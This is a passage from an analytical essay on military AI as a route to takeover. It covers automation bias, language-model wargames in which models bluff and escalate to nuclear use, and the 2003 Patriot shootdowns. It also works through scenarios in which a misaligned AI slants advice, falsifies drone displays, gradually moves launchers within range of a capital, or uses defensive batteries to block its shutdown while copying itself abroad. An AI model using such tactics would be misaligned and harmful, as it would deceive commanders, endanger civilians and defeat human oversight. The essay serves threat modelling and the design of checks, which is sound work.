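To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 80 out of 100 people identify a plane correctly, and 20 of those 80 switch to the wrong answer after bad advice. The adviser has changed a fifth of the group's decisions without having authority over any of them. The study's main finding was that people's trust depended on how much they knew about AI, but the relationship wasn't linear. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

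This result is a little worrying for a military that has introduced more than a million people to generative AI in under a year, since many of them probably now know a little about it. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on whether they identified a plane correctly. Staff officers have training, colleagues and careers at stake, which may make them more careful, but they may also be in a hurry, which could make them less so.

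The aircraft task is also easier to check than most military advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar task to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. A wrong recommendation contradicted something participants could see in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips or the tail. An officer who reads an AI's summary of 300 intercepted messages can't check it this way unless somebody goes back to the messages.

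### Language models in simulated wars

Automation bias would do little harm if the advice were always good. Researchers have had language models play national leaders in wargames to study what the models would recommend in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is the best-known early study. In each game, eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three starting situations. All five escalated in some of the games, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

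In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more demanding experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played itself once. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides chose at the same time, from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that model knew the change was unintended.

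All three models bluffed and reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Full strategic nuclear attacks happened only rarely, but Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use.

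Deadlines changed the results considerably. Claude won all of its games against rivals when there was no time limit, but only a third when there was one. Adding a time limit raised GPT-5.2's win rate from zero to 75%. One of the models looked passive in the open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. A military that tested such a model only in open-ended scenarios would have misjudged its willingness to use nuclear weapons.

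Payne's study shows that these models had skills a deceptive adviser would need, such as guessing what another party believes and saying something different from what they intended to do. The results are not evidence that the models were misaligned. The rules invited them to bluff, and a leader in a game has reasons to escalate that an adviser to a real government does not. The games also included no human who could have rejected a bad idea.

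The models' aggression may also be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier study's wargame and found that escalation fell substantially. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. This result is reassuring about models that recommend escalation because of how a question is phrased, but much less so about a model whose goals escalation would serve, because it could follow the instructions during tests and behave differently in a real crisis.

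### What a dishonest adviser could do

An adviser can influence a decision without stating anything false. It can leave out a report that a convoy carries refugees, or place its preferred option first in a list of three. It can choose whether to describe a plan as having "a 90% chance of stopping the landing" or "a 10% chance of losing the port".

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that the human decision becomes close to meaningless when agents built on language models combine the data. Such an agent chooses which sensors to trust and what to bring to the commander's attention, so it has largely made the decision before anyone sees a recommendation. Davidovic compares it to a police officer who shows a prosecutor all the evidence of guilt but leaves out the video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then brings charges in good faith,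 but the officer has determined the outcome. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, describes a similar power that a military can use against its opponent, filtering information and ranking options to push the opponent towards predictable choices. A misaligned AI adviser could do the same to its own commander.

The analogy is good, but it also shows the limits of this power. The trick works because the prosecutor has only one source. In the analogy the truth comes out months later, and after that no prosecutor would trust the officer. Davidovic answers a different objection, that people could watch the agent as it works, by pointing out that nobody can follow thousands of data streams in real time. But an officer who checks a few items at random against the original reports would quite soon catch an agent that lies often.

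Suppose the coastal command's 60 staff officers ask a model 600 questions a day, and the model slants 12 of its answers each day. If each slanted answer independently has a 2% chance of making somebody suspicious, the model has less than a 0.1% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days (0.98³⁶⁰). If it slants only one answer a week, it has a 92% chance of going unnoticed for four weeks (0.98⁴). To avoid suspicion, a misaligned adviser would therefore have to answer honestly nearly all the time and slant its advice on only a few decisions. Wide use would help it mainly by giving it more decisions to choose from and by letting it build a record of good service. The same model may advise many staffs at once, which raises further problems, but each slanted answer still carries some risk of exposure.

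Competition between suppliers makes exposure more likely. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and that the Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok. An officer who distrusts one model's answer can ask another. This works well when a model misreads or misrepresents a document, but badly when the document itself is wrong. If all three models had read the same old entry on the building in Minab, they would probably all have called it a military site.

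A second opinion also helps only if somebody asks for one. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. After a notable strike, US analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the last of three stages of damage assessment. Cohen's sources say that by early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab, although an American official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That could be an improvement, provided the AI checking the intelligence doesn't depend on the same data and model as the one proposing the targets.

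Removing an AI adviser can take a while, although it should be easier than recalling a drone in flight, since an administrator can close the adviser's account. Early in 2026, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the company's limits on Claude's use. Anthropic's lawyers, citing press reports, argued that the military had used the company's tools to launch the attack on Iran within hours of the government's actions against Anthropic. In March the administration was still replacing Claude with rival models, and GZERO Media asked whether the Pentagon could remove the technology from its systems in the middle of a war. A force that plans with an AI every day may find it very hard to stop.

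### Starting a war is not the same as controlling an army

An AI adviser with no authority to use force could probably still do enormous harm, because people may willingly act on its misleading advice. Suppose an AI advising a coastal command reports that a fishing fleet is hiding an invasion force, and leaves out radio traffic that shows otherwise. The commander, with little time to decide, orders strike drones to sink the fleet. The neighbouring country retaliates, and within a week the two countries are in a war that neither government wanted.

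But at the end of that week, people still command the 400 strike drones. The AI has caused a catastrophe without gaining control of anything. It may even be worse off, because the enemy could bomb the data centre it runs on, and officers who discover that the fleet was harmless will want to know who told them about it. Much of the writing on wargames concerns escalation, which is a serious danger in itself, but recommending a nuclear strike does not by itself bring a model any closer to ruling a country.

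To gain control through advice alone, an AI would need people to give it that control. One approach, suggested by the history of coups, would be to persuade a general to seize power, since coups led by generals usually succeed. But the general would then be in charge, and would have good reason to be wary of an adviser that encourages coups. The AI would gain control only if the new ruler depended on it so heavily that it was in effect governing, and that dependence would have to last for years.

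An AI that only gives advice could also try to have defenders moved away. A planning AI, for example, could recommend an exercise that sends the loyal battalions 500 kilometres from the capital, and a busy staff might well agree. But somebody would still have to take the capital while the battalions were away, and the AI would have no forces of its own to do it.

So a misaligned adviser may gain most by arguing for more authority. People already make that argument in public. Nichols, for example, wants military leaders to stop treating AI agents as tools that only assist people and to organise them as units under human commanders. The adviser would only have to supply favourable evidence, some of which would be true. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command says that in the Iran war AI cut the time it took for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three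 seconds, and aircrews have good reason to want more improvements like that.

War makes this kind of persuasion easier, for the reasons that Kempkey and colleagues give, so an adviser that helped to start a war could benefit from it indirectly. This outcome is uncertain, because the war would have to favour delegation and commanders would have to choose this particular model. After a disaster like Minab, they might just as easily take authority away from AI systems.

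The peacetime version is less dramatic and perhaps more likely. The coastal commander asks the AI why two hostile drones got past the air-defence batteries last month. A radar was badly placed, and an officer took 40 seconds to approve the shot. The AI describes both causes accurately, but gives the radar one line and the officer a page, with a chart of approval times at all six batteries. It recommends letting the batteries fire without human approval at night. The commander, who has found the AI reliable for a year, checks the figures, finds them correct and signs the order.

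## Does standing permission to fire give an AI usable leverage?

The coastal commander has signed an order that lets six air-defence batteries fire at night without human approval. This gives a machine less power than it may seem to, because such orders come with limits, and a battery's software checks each object on its radar against those limits before launching anything.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the order lets the battery fire only at incoming missiles and attack drones, and only within a wedge of air over the sea, 60 degrees wide and 40 kilometres deep. Radar can't show an object's markings, so the software infers its class from how it flies. This order requires a speed above 150 kilometres an hour and an altitude below 3,000 metres, which rules out fishing boats and high-flying airliners. The battery then sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically,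 a system known as *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The permission lapses at dawn, and an operator at the console can hold fire at any time.

How much the operator can do depends on the weapon. The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems. In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The operator has few other ways to influence what the automatic mode does. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. Attitudes changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results.

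The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship against threats that have got past its other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can automatically search for missiles and fast aircraft, evaluate them, track them, shoot at them and check whether it has destroyed them. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* reports that an early version, in automatic control, ranked the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opened fire at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover the distance between those points in 18 seconds and hit the ship 12 seconds later. The operator can override the gun, but has at most half a minute to decide whether to do so.

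The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a *loitering munition*, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it and explodes. It finds radars by following their signals. People decide when to launch it and where it searches, but not which radar it hits. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) groups it with older autonomous weapons that behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. Whatever its orders, it can fly only until its fuel runs out and can explode only once.

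### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. These shootdowns are among the best-documented failures of standing permission to fire, and the first shows how a friendly aircraft can be shot down despite every limit on that permission.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The software of a Patriot battery below classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and the navigator.

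US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment. The British inquiry agreed that the equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. But the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists this failure as one of eight contributory factors. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified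 the Tornado as its course changed.

Commanders responded by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone would double-check before any missile was fired. In Hawley's account, this safeguard caused the next accident eleven days later. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

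Central Command gave a different account in its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and became more confident as their reports agreed, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If Central Command is right, people fired deliberately because they believed false information from their machines, whereas in Hawley's account an officer fired without meaning to.

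The error rate depends heavily on whether one counts engagements or flights. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine destroyed enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts about 41,000 coalition flights, which works out at one shootdown per 20,500 flights. The panel notes that with so many flights and some 60 Patriot units, even a very unlikely failure could happen. It judged the missile defence itself a substantial success.

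The panel also found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The panel recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's 2007 report traces the problem to earlier tests in which the system misclassified aircraft. Neither the software upgrades nor the training fully fixed this. Ding (2024) puts more weight on the software development decisions of senior procurement officials and contractors. Crews still make similar mistakes. Task & Purpose reports that in December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning American jets for anti-ship missiles and shot one down. The jet's crew ejected.

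The Patriot system that shot down the Tornado in 2003 followed fixed rules and had no aims of its own. If a misaligned AI had been classifying targets instead and wanted the Tornado destroyed, it could have labelled the jet a missile, and investigators would have found the same faulty transponder and hurried crew. Broad firing criteria let such an AI choose among ambiguous objects, but it would have had to wait for the right aircraft to fly into range, at an angle that made the label believable and without a working IFF reply.

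### What six batteries could do

The ammunition available is one measure of how much force the commander's order hands over. Suppose each of the six batteries has six launchers with four missiles each, or 144 missiles in total. If a battery fires two missiles at each target, as Central Command's account of the F/A-18 describes, the command can attack 72 targets before people have to reload.

Suppose each battery also has a Phalanx gun for close defence. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, mentions a land-based version that defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The Navy lists the ship version as having a 1,550-round magazine and firing 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft. Six guns with that magazine would hold 9,300 rounds in total, and each would run out after about 21 seconds of continuous fire at that rate.

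This is enough to cause a disaster, since 72 aircraft could carry thousands of people. In practice fewer aircraft would be lost, because flights would stop soon after the first few losses. The table applies the six tests for a takeover to this order and, for comparison, to a single Harpy.

| Test | Six batteries at night | One Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the use of force? | Whoever flies into the sector | The people who launch it |
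| How freely does it choose targets? | Fast, low objects that give no friendly reply | Any radar transmitting in its search area |
| How many units does it cover? | Six batteries | One munition |
| How long does it last without renewal? | Until dawn, on every night the order stands | Until its fuel runs out |
| How much human labour does it need? | Crews reload and repair the launchers and guns | A crew prepares each launch |
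| How fast can people withdraw it? | In seconds, if the operator is alert | At the latest, when it crashes or explodes |

Duration is the weakest limit on the batteries. The order permits firing only at night, but it stands until somebody cancels it, so a misaligned AI could wait for months. Waiting would be of little use unless somebody important flew through the sector.

Recall may also be harder in practice than it looks on paper. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But an institution can withdraw this authority quickly even where individual operators are slow. After the second shootdown the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units,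 barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more in that campaign. Hawley notes that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles arrived, because the approval process would often have been too slow to stop them. Commanders would have found it much harder to withdraw the permission under a continuing attack.

The batteries are the least useful tools for seizing power. They can't move by themselves. A Phalanx weighs about six tonnes and moves only with its ship or when a crew transports it. The Patriot is mobile, but the Arms Control Association describes a report after the invasion that called for much better off-road mobility. The batteries also can't seek out chosen victims, so a minister could avoid all 144 missiles by travelling by car. Nor can they hold ground, because a missile launcher can't guard hostages or occupy a television studio,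 as the Turkish rebels' soldiers did.

An air-defence AI might do more for a takeover by *not* firing. If it controlled all six batteries, it could classify an incoming attack as harmless and let the missiles through to a headquarters that stood in its way. But it would need somebody else to attack at the right time. The operators could also fire manually if they noticed, and a battery that let several missiles pass would soon be investigated. The AI could also create a reason to fire, since the false track in 2003 was enough to start a fatal sequence. To do that, it would have to alter what the radar operators see, which depends on access to the network rather than permission to fire.

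A typical air-defence order therefore gives an AI little leverage, although a mistake can do terrible harm. Giving the same permission to every air-defence battery in the country would multiply the possible deaths and could make it dangerous for anyone to fly, but the AI would still have no way to arrest a government or run a city.

### When the permission becomes more useful

Much of this reassurance depends on what the weapon is permitted to target. Unlike the Istanbul conscripts who fired into the air, a gun permitted to shoot at people in a marked street would aim at them, unless its designers had built in a similar restraint. Permission to target people would therefore give an AI attempting a takeover a replacement for soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

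The range of targets has already widened. The current Phalanx can also fire at helicopters, drones and small, fast boats. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list a border-defence robot that the Indian Army has demonstrated, and report that Russia has widely used the Lancet, a loitering munition said to use AI for targeting, in Ukraine. They also note that the same munition may switch between a mode in which people authorise the attack and one in which the AI carries it out. An official who knew only the weapon's model wouldn't know which kind of authority it had.

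Looser limits on place and time would also matter. A Harpy can search only while its fuel lasts, but a ground robot that recharges itself could guard a crossroads for months. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention the objection that the US definition of autonomous weapons is broad enough to cover naval mines. A mine can close a channel for years without any further decision, but it is a poor tool for a ruler because it threatens everyone who passes. A machine that could stay as long as a mine and let allies through would be much more useful.

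A weapon's position can determine whom it threatens. An air-defense battery on a remote headland threatens hostile missiles and the occasional passing aircraft. If it were moved beside the capital's airport under the same rules, it could be used to control who flies in and out. An AI that has standing permission to fire and also chooses the positions can therefore influence who comes within range without exceeding that permission. Human crews would still have to drive the launchers there, but they might not question the order in wartime.

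Permission to fire only in defence is still dangerous if the AI already has something to protect. Suppose the model that runs the batteries is in a data centre on the coast, and the commander has assigned two batteries to protect it from bombing. People then discover that the AI is misaligned and send soldiers by helicopter to shut it down. The AI needs six hours to copy itself to servers abroad. It doesn't have to start the fighting or choose the moment, because the soldiers have to come to it. Its two batteries hold 48 missiles, enough for 24 helicopters.

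Even here, people could get around the missiles in several ways. They could arrive by road, cut the power lines, or phone the operator and ask them to switch off the missiles. The AI's position would be much stronger if it also had guns with permission to fire at people on the access road, a backup power supply, and no human operators on the site. Each of these measures might look like ordinary protection for an important building.

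### Is the decision to fire the line to defend?

Many critics of military AI would put the main limit at the decision to use lethal force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues for this limit in *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), though it accepts that autonomy has real military value, above all where jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operators. But nobody can stop a weapon that has lost contact with people, so the loss of contact is an argument both for and against letting it fire by itself.

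ARI distinguishes modern AI from older systems such as the Patriot, whose mistakes engineers could trace to the rule that caused them. A trained model may be confidently wrong, without any warning, in a place unlike the one it was trained on. One of ARI's examples is Maven's image recognition, which was first trained mainly on data from operations in Afghanistan and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the developers added satellite images from there. Enemies can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on it, and a hostile intelligence service could corrupt a targeting model's training data.

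ARI considers a person who only watches such a system a weak safeguard, because time pressure makes automation bias worse. It cites the second Patriot shootdown as an example. It also cites *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems whose cases include three airliners shot down between 1988 and 2020. ARI takes from the study that decades of automation have made it seem normal for operators to confirm the machine's decisions instead of making their own.

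ARI therefore wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. The figure is based on research into how quickly people come to understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, they can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. ARI also wants the military to certify AI systems before it buys them, because a system's design largely determines how well anyone can supervise it later.

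The best part of ARI's proposal is that anyone who wanted to take the person out of the decision would have to justify it, instead of leaving others to argue for putting the person back. The five-second minimum is less convincing, because ARI itself writes that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, and that with so little time the difference between manual and automatic control becomes meaningless. The British inquiry, which had the flight data and witness statements, put the time at about a minute, and the crew still fired. ARI does say that time isn't enough without training and well-designed displays. The proposal's exemption for urgent defence would also probably cover the Patriot and the Phalanx, although much of ARI's historical evidence comes from air-defence accidents.

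ARI names three harms, friendly fire, civilian deaths and accidental escalation, but doesn't discuss takeover. The decision to fire is a sensible place for a rule against these three harms, because a person at that point has a last chance to spot a mistake. That holds even if standing permission to fire would barely help an AI seize power.

ARI could also have argued that if every weapon needed a person's consent for each shot, an AI that tried to seize a capital would risk the same refusals the Turkish rebels faced. Such a rule would matter little for one air-defence battery but a great deal for an army that had replaced most of its soldiers with machines. It would have to be built into the equipment, like the off-switch Forethought proposes.

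The protection gained by requiring human approval for each attack would depend on how many people had to agree and what they could see. Suppose a coastal command has 400 strike drones. At five seconds per approval, a single officer could approve attacks by all of them in about 33 minutes. The AI would have to deceive only that officer, perhaps by describing a loyal battalion on its way to the capital as an enemy column. If ten officers each controlled 40 drones and could look at the camera footage themselves, the AI would need approval from all ten to use every drone. If each officer had a one-in-five chance of refusing, independently of the others, the AI would get all 400 approvals only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), compared with 80% with a single officer.

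## What changes when one AI directs many platforms for days or weeks?

Ten officers who each approve attacks by 40 strike drones are a strong safeguard only while every drone stays with its own officer. If an AI assigns the drones and can pass a refused request to another officer, it needs one willing officer instead of ten. With the same independent one-in-five chance that each officer refuses, all ten will refuse only about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). The AI would almost certainly get its 400 approvals, unless the first officer to refuse warned the others. It could also wait for a night when the most trusting officer was on duty alone.

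An AI that directs military platforms for days or weeks can send them to its targets, even if it needs someone else's permission to fire, unlike an air-defence battery, which has to wait for targets to come within range.

### How an orchestrator works

Developers call the software for this job an *orchestrator*. The best-documented attempt to build one is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, an American contest with $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, launched it in January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on large numbers of cheap drones. DIU (2026) asked for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into commands for machines, and works with any make of vehicle across a whole fleet.

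Each drone now needs at least one trained person to steer it remotely in all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. The Pentagon wants one service member without special training to direct a whole group.

Suppose an officer in the coastal command tells an orchestrator to watch the northern inlets for two weeks, keep 40 scouts in reserve and raise the alarm if more than five boats leave together. The software first has to turn this order into something it can plan with. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who headed the Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest began, wanted people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. Here, the desired effect is a continuous watch, the constraint is the reserve, and the timing is two weeks. The officer gave no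 priorities, so if the software can't cover every inlet, it has to guess which matters most.

Next, the software plans which scouts will watch which inlets and when they will relieve one another. It sends each drone a route, a height and a camera angle in the format its model requires. The drones send back their positions, fuel levels and pictures. When fog covers an inlet or an engine fails, the software changes the plan and sends new commands. The officer receives alerts and summaries, and the cycle continues without further instructions until the two weeks end.

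If the 200 scouts fly six missions a day each, that one sentence produces 16,800 missions. The officer chose none of them individually.

How much authority an order delegates depends on its wording. DIU gave companies sample commands that the software must understand. One puts craft one to five in echelon left, a diagonal formation, which leaves the AI almost nothing to decide. Another tells the craft to hold position, save battery and wait for new tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software must then judge what counts as a threat and whether it has crossed the line, and the command doesn't specify what the craft should do next. If other standing orders let the craft attack, the command works much like the permission given to an air-defence battery, except that the craft can move and their permission doesn't expire at dawn.

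Breaking Defense describes one of the hardest technical problems as getting the AI to adapt its plan to new information without freezing up and asking a person what to do. That is a reasonable goal in battle, but it means developers will tend to count every question to a human as a fault. People get few chances to correct an AI that rarely asks them anything.

### Translating an order or deciding what it means

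Some defence officials have seen a risk in this. Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that people familiar with the contest, including officials, thought it important to limit generative AI to translation and not let it control the drones' behaviour.

The companies differed in how much of the work they would take on in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. OpenAI's part in one successful bid covers only converting a commander's instructions into digital ones, and excludes operating the swarm, integrating weapons and any authority over targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were expected to work on the entire project. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that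 Google withdrew in February, after its entry had succeeded and after an internal ethics review.

The officials' rule works well for narrow orders, because anyone can check whether a model has correctly translated a command to form a diagonal line. But a model that turns "keep the inlets closed this week" into routes and times has done most of the planning, even if its developers call this translation.

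Under a stricter version of the rule, the language model would fill in a short form with the area, the dates, the number of drones and the size of the reserve, and the officer would read it before anything moved. Conventional planning software with fixed rules would do the rest. That software has no aims of its own, so a misaligned language model could cheat only through the form the officer reads. If the language model also did the replanning, each of the 16,800 missions would give it another chance to pursue its own ends.

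The contest is also meant to cover much more than movement. Manson describes five phases that start with software alone and go on to live tests. The later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which suggests the software would be used from a weapon's take-off to its impact.

The competition was supposed to take six months. On 19 November 2026, the Department of War announced that the program had advanced, but it will not publish the results until the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, there is no official figure for how many vehicles one operator has directed or how often the software misunderstood an order.

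### Choosing the hour and the place

An AI that schedules patrols for weeks would be much freer than the Turkish rebels to choose when to act. It could wait until the loyal battalions were on exercise, the senior staff were asleep and the drones were fully fuelled. If the chance passed, it could carry on with ordinary patrols and nobody would know that it had been waiting.

The AI could also change which targets its weapons can reach. Suppose the strike drones fly up to 300 kilometres, and the capital lies 350 kilometres from the coast. The 400 drones sit on 40 launch trucks, ten to a truck. Each night, the AI moves one truck about 100 kilometres inland and gives a plausible reason, such as storm damage or enemy satellites overhead. After 20 nights, 200 strike drones can hit the capital. No drone has taken off, the AI has stayed within its authority, and each driver knows only about their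 own truck.

Anyone who looked at a map of all 40 trucks would notice this at once, so it is much easier to prevent than to discover by reviewing orders one by one. The commander could restrict the pattern directly by forbidding any launch site within range of the capital and having an officer outside the planning staff check the map every week. The ban would barely limit a command that faces the sea, but an army that fights near its own cities could not adopt it so easily.

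Unarmed scouts would also be useful to a takeover. They could follow ministers' cars, find the barracks where units were preparing to resist and show which bridges were undefended. Plotters have always needed such information, and the more people they asked for it, the more likely somebody was to reveal the plot.

Withdrawing the authority is also slower than with a battery, because somebody has to reach every drone that is already in the air.

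### What the operator can see

A pilot who flies one drone watches its camera feed. An operator with 50 drones in the air sees a map, a list of alerts and perhaps a few videos. The AI directing the drones selects most of what appears, so it both carries out the mission and reports on it.

This gives an AI orchestrator more power than a dishonest adviser has, because the orchestrator decides which evidence is collected. An officer who distrusts an adviser's summary of 300 intercepted messages can read the messages themselves. But if an orchestrator never sends a scout over an inlet, there is no footage of that inlet to check.

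DIU's guidance deals with part of this problem. Jamming or hills may cut the radio link, so the software has to show operators realistically which drones they can still reach and what the drones are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control", as quoted by Breaking Defense. For example, if the screen shows ten boats holding position but the link to them failed an hour ago, the operator will wrongly believe that a stop command would work. DIU's announcement also quotes Donovan as saying that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

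These requirements suit software that reports accurately but has bad radio links. A misaligned orchestrator could meet them in every test and later falsify the display. Jamming would make the false reports harder to detect. If a tenth of the drones lost contact on a normal day of fighting, five of the 50 in the air would be silent, and the AI could report five more as jammed while it used them elsewhere.

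A second source of information would make this much harder. Suppose each drone also sent its position and video straight to a separate screen, by a route the orchestrator couldn't alter, and an officer checked ten of the 50 drones at random each shift. If the AI had sent five drones somewhere they shouldn't be, the officer would have about a 31% chance of missing all five in one shift, and about a 3% chance over three shifts. Ten quick checks per shift would probably expose the AI within a day.

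The check works only if the officer knows where each drone should be without asking the orchestrator, and even then, footage of empty sea looks much the same in the right place as in the wrong one. The check also can't catch an AI that sends every drone exactly where it reports sending it but deliberately plans the patrols badly. To catch that, someone has to look for places no drone has visited that week.

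### When 300 people stop work

An orchestrator replaces pilots first. If the 200 scouts each fly six one-hour missions a day, an average of 50 are in the air at any moment. With one pilot per drone and three shifts a day, the command would need 150 pilots. With an orchestrator, it might need only three operators, one for each shift. That would leave 147 fewer people who could refuse an odd order or mention it to someone else.

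Suppose the 300 people who still fuel, load and repair the machines learn that the AI is misaligned, and they all stop work. Suppose also, to be generous to the AI, that every strike drone is already fuelled and on a launcher that the software can trigger. The AI then has 400 strikes. It can use them all in an hour or a few each day, but it can't replace any. If it takes four drones to stop an armoured vehicle, the whole stock would stop 100 vehicles, or roughly two battalions' worth.

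The scouts would not last long either. If each can fly for eight hours on a full tank, 200 full tanks give 1,600 flight hours. At the normal pace of 1,200 flight hours a day, the fuel would run out after 32 hours. If the AI watched only 20 places at a time, it would last 80 hours. Either way, the scouts would be grounded before the middle of the week that a coup must last to count as a success in Singh's data.

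Both figures are upper limits, because some fuel tanks would be half empty at noon and the 300 people know where the launchers stand and how to disable them. The AI would need to use some of its drones to guard the others from its own ground crews.

However, ground crews stop work only once they know that something is wrong, and they are badly placed to find out. A loader sees a drone, a fuel order and a launch time, but usually not the target, so crews would go on preparing the machines as long as the AI's orders looked routine. The AI's dependence on human labour therefore gives little warning of a takeover, but it tightly limits how long the AI could fight after people noticed.

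Robots could remove much of that limit. Suppose the launchers reload themselves from a depot with 2,000 more strike drones, at a rate of 100 a day, and the scouts refuel automatically. The AI then has 2,400 strikes, spread over about 20 days. Keeping 20 scouts in the air around the clock takes 480 flight hours a day. If one scout fails every 400 flight hours and nobody repairs it, the fleet loses 1.2 a day and shrinks from 200 to 20 in 150 days.

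| After the support staff stop work | People load and refuel | Machines load and refuel |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes the AI can still make | 400 | 2,400 |
| Time for which launchers receive new drones | None | 20 days |
| Time for which scouts can watch 20 places | 80 hours | About 150 days |

All these figures are invented, and they leave out fuel lorries and the loading robots' own breakdowns. But they suggest that refuelling and reloading matter far more than repair in the first weeks. A military that automated refuelling and reloading but kept its human mechanics might believe it had preserved a safeguard, even though the mechanics' refusal to work would take months to have much effect.

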